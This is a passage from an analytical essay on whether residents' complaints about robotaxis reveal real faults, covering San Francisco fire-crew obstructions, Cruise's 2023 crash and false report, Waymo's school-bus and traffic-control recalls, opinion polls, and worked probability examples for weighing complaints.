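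Another objection is that people in a city have conflicting interests. The runner who feels the pain is also the one who benefits from resting her knee, but in a city these are different people. A cyclist may want robotaxis kept out of the bike lane, while a blind passenger wants to be dropped at the kerb on the other side of it. Removing the cars would help the cyclist but harm the passenger. Bauer accepts that a social system is unlikely to produce a single account of what is wrong, because different centres of power compete for attention. He also notes that an effect can be useful at one level and harmful at another. Pain is therefore a reasonable model for how a problem gets noticed, but not for deciding whose interest should prevail.

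Disagreement can nevertheless help people identify the problem. In *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment* (1986), Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, argued that public controversies can partly serve as technology assessment, the formal study of a technology's likely consequences. People on each side have reason to look for effects that the other side has overlooked and to challenge its weaker claims. A controversy can therefore reveal more than the bare alarm that Lawrence compared to pain.

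When San Francisco argued for slower expansion in its 2023 dispute with Waymo, it exposed a gap in the evidence, which didn't show whether Waymo's cars blocked traffic less because they drove better or because they drove less. The public reports the city requested could have helped answer that question.

People don't always learn much from a controversy. Each side may look only for evidence that helps it win, and the side with more money can usually search for longer. A dispute over robotaxis can also go on for years without teaching anyone much if only the company can see the data that would resolve it.

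## Have residents' complaints been borne out by later findings?

If bystanders notice problems that a company's figures leave out, some of their complaints should match faults that investigators later confirm. The match has to be specific. A complaint that robotaxis block buses isn't borne out when a robotaxi drives into a flood. What the company was counting at the time also matters, because a complaint adds less if the company already knew of the problem.

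### Fire engines in San Francisco

During 2023, San Francisco firefighters filed a report whenever a robotaxi got in their way. They called these reports "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023) reports that fire chief Jeanine Nicholson had counted 39 cases that year by late June. On 7 August, three days before the state vote on paid rides, she told a hearing that there had been 55, including five over the previous weekend. OECD's *Self-Driving Cars Disrupt Emergency Services and Raise Privacy Concerns in San Francisco* (2023) gives 66, but that summary is machine-written and may cover a longer period, so the chief's count is safer to use.

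Some robotaxis stopped in front of fire stations, so the fire department had to send crews from farther away. Others blocked one-way streets, and fire engines had to back out. One drove into an active fire scene and parked on a hose.

The companies gave much lower numbers at the same hearing, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023). Cruise said its staff had retrieved stuck cars 177 times since January, over almost 2.1 million miles. Only two of those cases involved the city's emergency crews, who got round the car both times. Waymo found 58 unexpected stops in six months, and emergency workers were present at four of them.

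The companies counted six cases and the fire department 55, largely because they were counting different things. Both companies counted only cars that somebody had to retrieve, and Waymo left out trips without a public rider. A car that drove into a fire scene and then left by itself would be in neither company's count. Julia Friedlander of SFMTA, the city's transport agency, said officials had reviewed a handful of the city's incidents with the companies, and none fit the companies' categories. The city chose those few incidents, but they are direct evidence for the middle version of the claim, that people object to conduct that existing metrics omit.

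Cruise also said its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times and had got through all but 17 on their own or with remote help. The fire department answers more than 160,000 calls a year, so 55 reports in seven months is roughly one for every 1,700 calls. Nicholson replied that 55 is a lot "if it's your family", because a fire can double in size in a minute.

Public resistance itself caused some of the stoppages. Cruise attributed about 22% of its vehicle retrievals, or roughly 39, to people slashing tyres, breaking windows or otherwise interfering with the cars. Anyone stuck behind one of those cars could have mistakenly blamed its software.

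On 17 August, a week after the vote, a Cruise car and a fire truck on its way to an emergency collided, and a passenger went to hospital. Cruise agreed to take half its cars off the city's streets (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*). In its appeal against the vote, the City and County of San Francisco argued that the car had failed to yield as the law required. The city was a party to the dispute, and one collision doesn't establish a pattern. But the fire department had complained about the cars getting in the way of fire engines, and a commissioner had noted at the hearing that nobody had yet been injured.

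No state agency appears to have checked the 55 reports individually. The best official support for them came in 2026, when the DMV began requiring companies to report whether a stalled car had blocked an emergency crew. In doing so, the DMV accepted that regulators had lacked this information, but not that every report was accurate.

Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its software since the incidents it discussed with the fire department. It could also authorise emergency workers to drive a stuck car, a feature it had built at the request of crews in Phoenix. Nicholson did not think driving stuck cars was her firefighters' job. According to the city's presentation (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*), both companies had blamed some of the incidents on mistakes by remote workers.

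### Cruise's crash and its false report

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then it had recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision. General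 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Residents and firefighters had mostly complained about cars that stopped and stayed put, but this car moved after hitting someone, when it should have stayed still. It moved to get out of the lane, which is what many people wanted stalled cars to do. There is no evidence that their complaints influenced the design. But an engineer who had read all 55 fire department reports would have had little reason to examine how the software determines whether a car pulls over after hitting someone.

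There was no warning in Cruise's crash figures either. The company had told the August hearing that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

Later findings came closer to supporting the complaints about secrecy. Nicholson had told the hearing that the companies offered "zero transparency into their data", and the city's slides reproduced Cruise's answers to federal questions with the numbers blacked out. In September, Bay Area members of Congress sought more safety data from both companies. Cruise replied that it followed its regulators' reporting requirements, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2023). Within weeks it had filed the false report. The critics had not shown that Cruise was dishonest, since withholding figures as confidential is very different from deceiving an investigator.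 But they were right that officials depended on what Cruise chose to tell them.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation based on a single media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

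They were right to suspect more cases. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, found that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

None of these passes led to a collision, so they would not have appeared in a crash rate. But according to the recall report Waymo filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's own monitoring picked up a case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October, after the federal investigation had begun. It might have found and fixed the fault without any outside complaint, or it might have taken longer.

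The cause was a feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update in August 2025, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. This was an execution failure, since Waymo wanted its cars to wait, but it arose from a conflict between two groups of bystanders. Bus passengers don't want robotaxis to delay them, which San Franciscans had complained about, but children getting off a school bus need the cars to stay still. The new software gives priority to staying still for the children.

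Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It wrote to the district on 5 November to say updates were in place, and the district then counted five more violations in about two weeks. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. But by late January 2026 the count had reached 23, and the district said violations had continued after Waymo's December recall, according to Education Week (2026). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling, but Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

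In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening an inquiry doesn't establish that the fix failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. So far, the evidence supports the district's view of the November update more than Waymo's.

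Human drivers pass school buses illegally too. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but it passed the bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the district by all drivers.

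Waymo's share of that total is tiny, but so is its share of Austin's traffic, and nobody has published how many stopped buses its cars meet. The comparison also doesn't make the complaint unfair, because the district holds human drivers to the same law. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault can recur in every car that runs the same version.

### Officers in junctions and a jam on 4 July

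At the August 2023 hearing, San Francisco asked that robotaxis respond immediately to people directing traffic. Nicholson showed photographs of two cars that had not done so. The city said in its slides that this matters at special events, during motorcades, after storm damage and when traffic lights are broken, and that an officer can't safely leave a junction to talk to a remote worker about one car.

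In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet over how its cars respond to hand signals at junctions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

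The recall only partly supports the city's complaint. In 2023 the city described cars that didn't respond to an officer at all, while the car in the recall responded at first. The city had identified a task that was difficult for the cars, but not this way of failing at it. Without figures for how often each failure occurred, it's hard to say whether the cars had become much better at the task in the three years between the complaint and the recall.

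The traffic jam of 4 July 2026 is harder to judge. After a fireworks display in San Francisco, dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, but nobody was reported hurt, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Uber, which competes with Waymo, wrote a letter blaming Waymo's cars for several key obstructions. But Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people had come than expected, many in their own cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about Waymo's part in the jam.

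No official finding has been published on how much of the delay Waymo caused, so this case doesn't yet count for or against the complaints. Its cars may have blocked the streets or been stuck in the same traffic as everyone else's. Their logs could help by showing whether traffic was still moving when the first of them stopped. The city had listed special events as a problem in 2023, but predicting trouble after a fireworks display takes little inside knowledge.

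### Fears that didn't come true and faults that campaigners missed

The most widespread fear was that robotaxis would hit people. The crash-rate studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Some residents may have described near misses accurately, but anyone who inferred that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers was wrong.

Residents can also be right that stalled cars are becoming more common but wrong to conclude that the cars are getting worse. Friedlander said in August 2023 that things were "not getting better", because the city was receiving more reports each month. It had almost 600 of all kinds by then, some from people who couldn't tell which company's car they had seen. But Cruise said its rate of retrievals had fallen to one per 30,000 miles in June, from an average of one per 11,500 since January, and Waymo reported an 80% fall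 in its rate of unexpected stops. If the fleets were growing fast enough, residents could have seen more stalled cars even as each car stalled less often. Publicity may also have led more people to report them.

Some accusations have never been resolved. After a mass shooting in the Mission District in June 2023, people claimed a Cruise car had obstructed emergency crews. In a video from the scene, somebody shouts that the car is blocking them, and the car doesn't appear to move. Cruise insisted the car had behaved properly, and SFist called the accusation unproven.

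Some people had already complained that Waymo's cars were too aggressive around schools when one, travelling at 17 miles per hour, hit a student near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026. She had crossed quickly from between two vehicles and walked to the kerb afterwards, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The preliminary findings don't establish whether a more cautious car would have avoided her.

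Residents' campaigns also missed some serious faults. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later it recalled cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). The problem continued, and Rivers reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, after which Waymo stopped using freeways altogether.

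The best-documented campaigns did not mention floods or freeways. The closest example is San Francisco's request in 2023 for cars that were better at recognising caution tape and cones around emergencies. Pedestrians and cyclists see little of what happens on freeways, and the road crews who do see it are unlikely to campaign about it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the cars behave well on freeways.

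### Hits, misses and the data that would settle it

The table compares the main complaints with later findings. It also includes three faults that complainants had not raised, two of them in the last row.

| Complaint | What emerged later | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis get in the way of fire crews | Cruise car collided with a fire truck; the state now requires reports of blocked crews | Largely |
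| Companies withhold safety data | Cruise admitted filing a false report | Partly |
| None about moving after a collision | Cruise car dragged a woman; permits suspended | Fault missed |
| Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses | Recall in December 2025 | Yes |
| Waymo's school-bus fix didn't work | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after it; inquiry open | Probably |
| Robotaxis ignore people directing traffic | Recall in November 2026 for a related fault | Partly |
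| Waymo worsened the 4 July jam | No official finding | Unresolved |
| Robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers | Waymo's cars crash less often | No, for Waymo |
| None about floods or freeway construction | Recalls in May, June and November 2026 | Faults missed |

These cases are known largely because they made the news, so counting the rows won't show how often residents' complaints are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents make 100 complaints and a thorough investigation would confirm 20. Journalists cover half of those 20, but only one in twenty of the other 80. The public hears of 10 complaints that were right and 4 that were wrong, so complaints seem to be right 71% of the time when the true figure is 20%. No one has published the figures needed to correct for this.

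The complaints that later findings supported also came mostly from institutions. Firefighters go out on hundreds of calls a day and can write down what a car did each time. Austin's school district had video and a clear law to compare it with. The activists who put cones on robotaxis in July 2023 also complained about blocked emergency vehicles, so street protesters can be right too, but a developer could have learned far more about the problem from the fire department's reports than from the protest. None of the matches in the table depends on vandalism or a petition alone, so the fire department's record is not evidence that those are reliable signals.

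NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a model for part of a better dataset. In it, investigators asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what complaints the company had received and how it first learned of each incident. Dividing incidents by encounters would give a proper rate, and knowing how Waymo learned of each incident would show whether outsiders had noticed a fault before the company did.

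Researchers could extend this to other faults by taking a random sample of streets and weeks, including those without complaints. Reviewers would check the cars' video and logs against a list of faults agreed in advance, without knowing where anyone had complained. The list would have to include blocked lanes and driveways as well as crashes. Two rates would then matter:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{samples with a fault and an earlier complaint}}{\text{all samples with a fault}}$$

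$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{samples with a complaint but no fault}}{\text{all samples without a fault}}$$

Complaints are a signal if people complain more often when there is a real problem (the hit rate) than when there isn't one (the false alarm rate). Researchers could calculate both rates separately for firefighters, schools, individual residents and protesters, and count the hits that the company's own metrics missed.

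The main obstacle to checking residents' complaints is access to data. According to The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets*, San Francisco collects some of the worst examples, but many close calls go unrecorded, and robotaxi companies have been reluctant to give the city data, citing trade secrets and riders' privacy. A state or federal regulator could address much of these concerns by having its own staff review the video and publishing only incident rates.

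## When does resistance mislead?

Regulators who reviewed the cars' video would find that people in some districts had complained about robotaxis that behaved well, and that some robotaxis had behaved badly without anyone complaining. Either mismatch can send a developer's engineers to the wrong street, and the causes of both are partly predictable.

### Resistance where the driving is fine

People who drive for a living have reason to oppose robotaxis no matter how well the cars drive, and some evidence supports their worry about income. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The data come from Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings. In five metropolitan areas with robotaxis, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3% in late 2025,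 according to Quartz.

However, in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market. Some of its figures are also good for drivers. Over two years, bonus pay per trip rose by 186% in robotaxi cities and by 41% nationwide. Whatever the cause, a driver who has lost fares would presumably protest just as loudly if the robotaxis worked perfectly.

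Other people harass the cars because they are drunk or looking for fun, like some of those who confronted Waymo's vans in Chandler. Nordhoff mentions people who step in front of the cars to test what they can do. Robotaxis are unusually safe to provoke because they are built to stop for people and have no driver to get out and argue. Any car that reliably gives way will therefore probably face some harassment, which might even increase as the cars get better at stopping.

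A robotaxi can also be a convenient target for people angry about something else, as the slogans and wrecked scooters in Los Angeles suggested.

Finally, some people may dislike the machines only because they are new. If so, their resistance should fade even if the machines never change.

### What a cluster of complaints is worth

These causes make complaints weaker evidence of a fault, but not worthless. An example with invented numbers shows how much they might still be worth. A regulator oversees 2,000 districts, and robotaxis have a real behaviour fault in 10% of them, or 200. Clusters of complaints appear in 60% of the faulty districts and 15% of the sound ones. That makes 120 clusters with a fault behind them and 270 without, so the chance that a district with a cluster has a fault is

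$$\frac{120}{120+270} \approx 31\%.$$

The cluster has tripled the chance of a fault, but false alarms still outnumber real ones by more than two to one. There are nine times as many sound districts as faulty ones, so even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them.

Now add a fire department that logs every time a robotaxi gets in a crew's way. Say that the log shows a pattern of trouble in 60% of faulty districts and 10% of sound ones, which makes such a pattern six times likelier under a fault. If the log is independent of the complaints, it will show the pattern in 72 of the 120 faulty districts with clusters and in 27 of the 270 sound ones. The chance of a fault is then

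$$\frac{72}{72+27} \approx 73\%.$$

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. The cluster is four times likelier under a fault, and the log pattern six times likelier, so

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 6 = \frac{24}{9},$$

and odds of 24 to 9 are again a chance of about 73%.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the log and the complaints are independent given whether the district has a fault. If residents had only read about the log in a newspaper and repeated it to the regulator, their complaints would add no evidence, and the odds would be 6 to 9, a chance of 40%.

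### Thirty eggs from one man

Suppose an analyst treated each of the Denver egg-thrower's 30 or so attacks as independent evidence, four times as likely if there is a fault as if there isn't. Five attacks would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 99%, and 30 would make it practically certain.

It is a mistake to multiply the odds of a fault again for each further attack by the same person. A man who has thrown one egg at a robotaxi will probably throw another whether or not the cars have a fault. His second egg is then about as likely in a district with sound cars as in one with faulty cars, so it leaves the odds about the same.

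Signatures that follow a single news report have a similar weakness, as do letters copied from a template. Repeated complaints from one person can still be worth checking, though. If a resident writes down 12 dates and junctions, the company can check each against its logs and may confirm 12 separate incidents. The evidence then comes mostly from the logs, so it matters much less that one person supplied the list.

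### Faults that draw no complaints

In the invented example, 80 of the 200 faulty districts have no cluster of complaints. There are 1,610 of these quiet districts in total, so about 5% of them have a fault, compared with 10% of all districts. That would be reassuring if people everywhere were equally likely to complain.

A cleaner who works nights might keep missing her bus because robotaxis wait in the stop. To complain, she would have to find out which agency is responsible and fill in a form in her second language, between two jobs, and she might doubt that anyone would answer. If clusters of complaints appear in only 20% of faulty districts like hers, and in 5% of sound ones, the absence of a cluster lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%. A cluster there would still be four times as likely with a fault as without one, so it would deserve as much attention as a cluster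 anywhere else. But a company that sent its engineers wherever it received the most complaints would rarely send them to her district.

Researchers can miss the same people. Nordhoff points out that most studies of whether people accept self-driving vehicles used early adopters, who were mostly men, young or middle-aged, and keen on technology. These studies largely left out people with special needs, who may have the most to gain. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) is based on interviews with San Francisco voters in English and Chinese, which excluded residents who speak only Spanish or can't vote.

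Asking people directly can reveal concerns that complaints miss. In London, disabled people were more likely than others to worry about how a robotaxi would respond to unexpected situations, according to the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

### Do the objectors speak for anyone else?

Public hearings attract people who feel strongly, so the split at a hearing may not match public opinion. When Oregon legislators held a hearing on a robotaxi bill in February 2026, the official record listed 60 people against it (81%) and 14 for it, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026).

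GrowSF, an advocacy group, published polls of San Francisco voters from September 2023 and July 2025. In the first, 51% opposed letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city and 44% supported it. The activists who put traffic cones on the cars in July 2023 therefore shared a view held by about half the city's voters, though those voters may not have approved of the cones.

By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%. GrowSF concludes that the cars' performance won over their most vocal critics. That may be right, but its polls don't show that the same people changed their minds. Cruise, which was still operating in September 2023, had also gone by 2025. If people had objected to Cruise's conduct, opinion may have improved because its cars left, and the 2023 opposition would have been a good signal rather than a passing reaction.

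The wording of a poll also affects its results. GrowSF asked people whether they supported or opposed the cars, while the San Francisco Chronicle's 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters also recorded mixed feelings. In the Chronicle's poll, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Some of GrowSF's 67% probably had mixed feelings too.

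In the Chronicle poll, 30% of self-described progressives opposed robotaxis, compared with 10% of moderates. Both groups live in the same city with the same robotaxis, so the gap probably has more to do with their views on companies and jobs than with how the cars drive.

Opinion is less favourable in most places where the cars are newer or have not arrived. YouGov polled Londoners for the Greater London Authority before robotaxis opened to the public there. Londoners may be unusually wary, since Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. The Texas poll in FOX 4's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles* (2026) came from Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), which appears to favour stricter rules.

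Polling firms ran three of the other surveys, reported in Axios' *Poll: Denverites aren't ready to let Waymo take the wheel* (2026), City & State's *Poll: New Yorkers not that interested in hailing a robotaxi* (2026) and Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026). The Los Angeles figures come from the University of Southern California's *What Angelenos Think About Driverless Cars* (2026).

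| Place and date | Commissioned or run by | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, January 2026 | Slingshot Strategies | 500 residents | 32% interested in riding |
| Los Angeles County, February–May 2026 | University of Southern California | 1,280 residents | 9% think driverless taxis safe from accidents; 12% think so of Uber and Lyft |
| London, June 2026 | Greater London Authority | 1,053 adults | 29% support; 42% oppose |
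| Austin, Dallas and Houston, June 2026 | SAVE-US | Not reported | 36%, 25% and 22% think the vehicles safe |
| Denver, August 2026 | Colorado Polling Institute | 400 likely voters | 32% likely to ride; 58% unlikely; 10% already have |
| Toronto, November 2026 | Liaison Strategies | Not reported | Would accept testing only with a human driver |

These polls show that unease is common, but they can't show whether the cars misbehave. Few Los Angeles residents rated driverless taxis safe from accidents, despite strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Most of the questions are also about riding in the cars or allowing them, not encountering them on the street.

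*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports on a survey that asked about sharing the street with self-driving cars as well as riding in them. The TBD National Center, a transport research centre, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Only 22% said they would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, and about 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in one.

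### What ridership adds

People pay for robotaxi rides, but that doesn't necessarily make ridership better evidence than a poll, because customers are still a small share of the people who live alongside the cars. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard. In the Los Angeles survey, 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the past year, compared with 28% for services such as Uber and Lyft.

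Ride counts, like egg counts, can overstate how many people are involved, since one Waymo commuter may take 40 rides a month. If the average rider took five trips that September (an invented figure), about 300,000 people, less than 1% of California's population, took all 1.53 million trips.

Grievances don't necessarily fall as rides increase, either. Hubbard reports that complaints rose in the third quarter of 2026 while collisions fell from 291 to 201, so at least in that quarter, complaints did not simply rise and fall with collisions.

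### Whether people get used to the cars

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable riding in one than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In Batur and Pendyala's data, 72% of past riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

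Some of this gap must exist before anyone gets in, because nervous people are less likely to order a robotaxi. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated than average. A company could separate the effect of riding from these existing differences by giving away rides in a lottery and later comparing the winners with the losers.

Living near robotaxis may also make people more accepting of them. Slingshot Strategies surveyed more than 3,000 Americans for its Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that 52% of respondents in areas Waymo serves thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo may have chosen cities that were friendlier to robotaxis to begin with.

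Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, UPI reported, though many more people had encountered the cars by then.

The Texas poll suggests that experience may make people more discerning. Waymo was operating in Austin before it reached Dallas or Houston, and Austin residents were the most likely to think autonomous vehicles are safe. But they were also the most likely to say that Tesla should not operate its robotaxis (73%, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas). If resistance were only a reaction to novelty, we would expect opposition to Tesla to be lower in Austin too.

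Familiarity also doesn't seem to reduce people's desire to be consulted. About three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and those who had ridden were just as likely to want this as those who hadn't. So a company shouldn't expect complaints like Elizabeth O'Polka's, that nobody had asked her family, to fade as people get used to the technology.

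### A driver with something to lose can still be right

An economic motive makes some complaints weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drivers' union would object to robotaxis in 90% of faulty districts and 80% of sound ones. Its objection would raise the chance of a fault only from 10% to 11%, because the union would probably have objected even if there were no fault.

But that discount applies to the union's objection, not to everything it reports. *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from a drivers' union, calls the cars "job-killing" and urges regulators to refuse permits. It also alleges that robotaxis have trapped passengers and driven into oncoming lanes. Whether a car drove into an oncoming lane doesn't depend on who reported it or why, and video could settle it. The union's motive is a reason to check the claim, and to remember that the union had no reason to list trips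 that went well.

A group can be right about a specific problem and still be wrong about overall safety. Rogelberg reports that drivers' unions say robotaxis can't cope with severe weather and road hazards, and so fail to make roads safer. Waymo had already recalled its cars over flooded lanes and freeway construction zones, which supports the unions' claim about hazards. But their conclusion that robotaxis don't make roads safer fits poorly with the evidence on Waymo's crash rate.

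Some economic objections don't depend on how the cars drive. A taxi driver who says robotaxis will take away his livelihood may be right, and losing it would be a real harm, but his objection isn't evidence of a fault in the cars. It is about deployment, and a city or legislature has to decide how much weight to give it.

An objection is invalid if it relies on factual errors or an unreasonable demand, and people with no money at stake can make invalid objections too. Companies also have financial motives, but Waymo's interest in defeating the Minneapolis ordinance didn't make it wrong about the cost of monitors.

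### If delay costs lives

Even if every complaint were accurate, there would be a strong case against delaying robotaxis in response. If they prevent serious injuries, every month of delay leaves some people hurt who would otherwise have been safe. De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, points out that someone who gets home safely because of a robotaxi will never know it. The people who benefit in this way therefore can't testify about it to a council.

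In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled how delaying self-driving cars would affect road deaths in the US. In one scenario, Americans could buy the cars from 2020, when they were only 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, and the cars saved 580,000 lives by 2070. The earlier release saved more lives mainly because the cars were on the road for 20 more years and improved as they drove more miles.

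Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined, but that result depends on assumptions such as how fast the cars improve. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

Doctors now make this argument with real crash data. In an essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares robotaxis to a treatment that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that he and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter in May 2026 urging governments to remove unwarranted barriers. They cited a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees. Slotkin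 said that neither he nor Topol was paid for the campaign or had a financial interest in any autonomous vehicle company.

Grounding Waymo's fleet to clear some driveways would probably do more harm than good. The company's figures imply that its cars avert roughly one very serious crash for every 5 million miles they drive. At 4 million miles a week, grounding the fleet for a year would lead to about 40 more such crashes if human drivers covered the same distance. The increase would be closer to 20 if they covered only the miles that now have a rider aboard, which are about half the total.

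Critics doubt that the benefits are so large or so certain. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports an estimate that Waymo would need to drive about 2 billion miles before its death rate could be clearly compared with that of human drivers. He also argues that if robotaxis lead people to travel more by car, deaths per person might not fall even if deaths per mile do. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* notes that American robotaxi companies had fewer than 4,000 cars in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. These points are good reasons to doubt forecasts of hundreds of thousands of lives saved. They do much less to weaken the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries per mile, so the argument from delay still has force for Waymo at its present size.

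But the argument is about how soon and how widely the cars should drive, and it doesn't show that any complaint is false. A robotaxi can prevent injuries on average and still block an ambulance. Doctors keep recording a drug's side effects even when they stop a trial early because the drug works. In their letter, the clinicians also ask for stronger reporting requirements for every company.

If robotaxis save lives, fixing their faults is also more urgent, because a fault can injure people and reduce public support for the cars. Kalra warned that a major backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. Cruise lost its permits and then its robotaxi business within about 14 months of one crash and the company's misleading account of it. People who want more robotaxis on the road therefore have good reason to look into complaints early.

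Governments have options between letting robotaxis run as they are and keeping them off the road. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues that the cars' effect on society depends on how governments regulate them. Companies can also fix many faults without pausing service by updating the cars' software, as Waymo tried to do with its school-bus fault.

The conflict is real when the remedy is to keep cars off the road, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do while students were travelling. But a narrow pause can do little harm. If Austin had 5% of Waymo's miles and a fifth of those fell in school travel hours (both invented figures), pausing during those hours would lead to one more very serious crash every two and a half to five years. Austin's parents and officials could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that risk to stop the cars from passing school buses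 while children were getting off.

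## How can developers learn from resistance responsibly?

Most complaints don't require a company to pause its service. From 28 July 2024, Waymo's cars honked at one another at night in a San Francisco car park beside blocks of flats, where they waited between rides. Waymo told Business Insider that it had recently programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them. The honking helped to prevent low-speed collisions in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to happen so often in its own car park.

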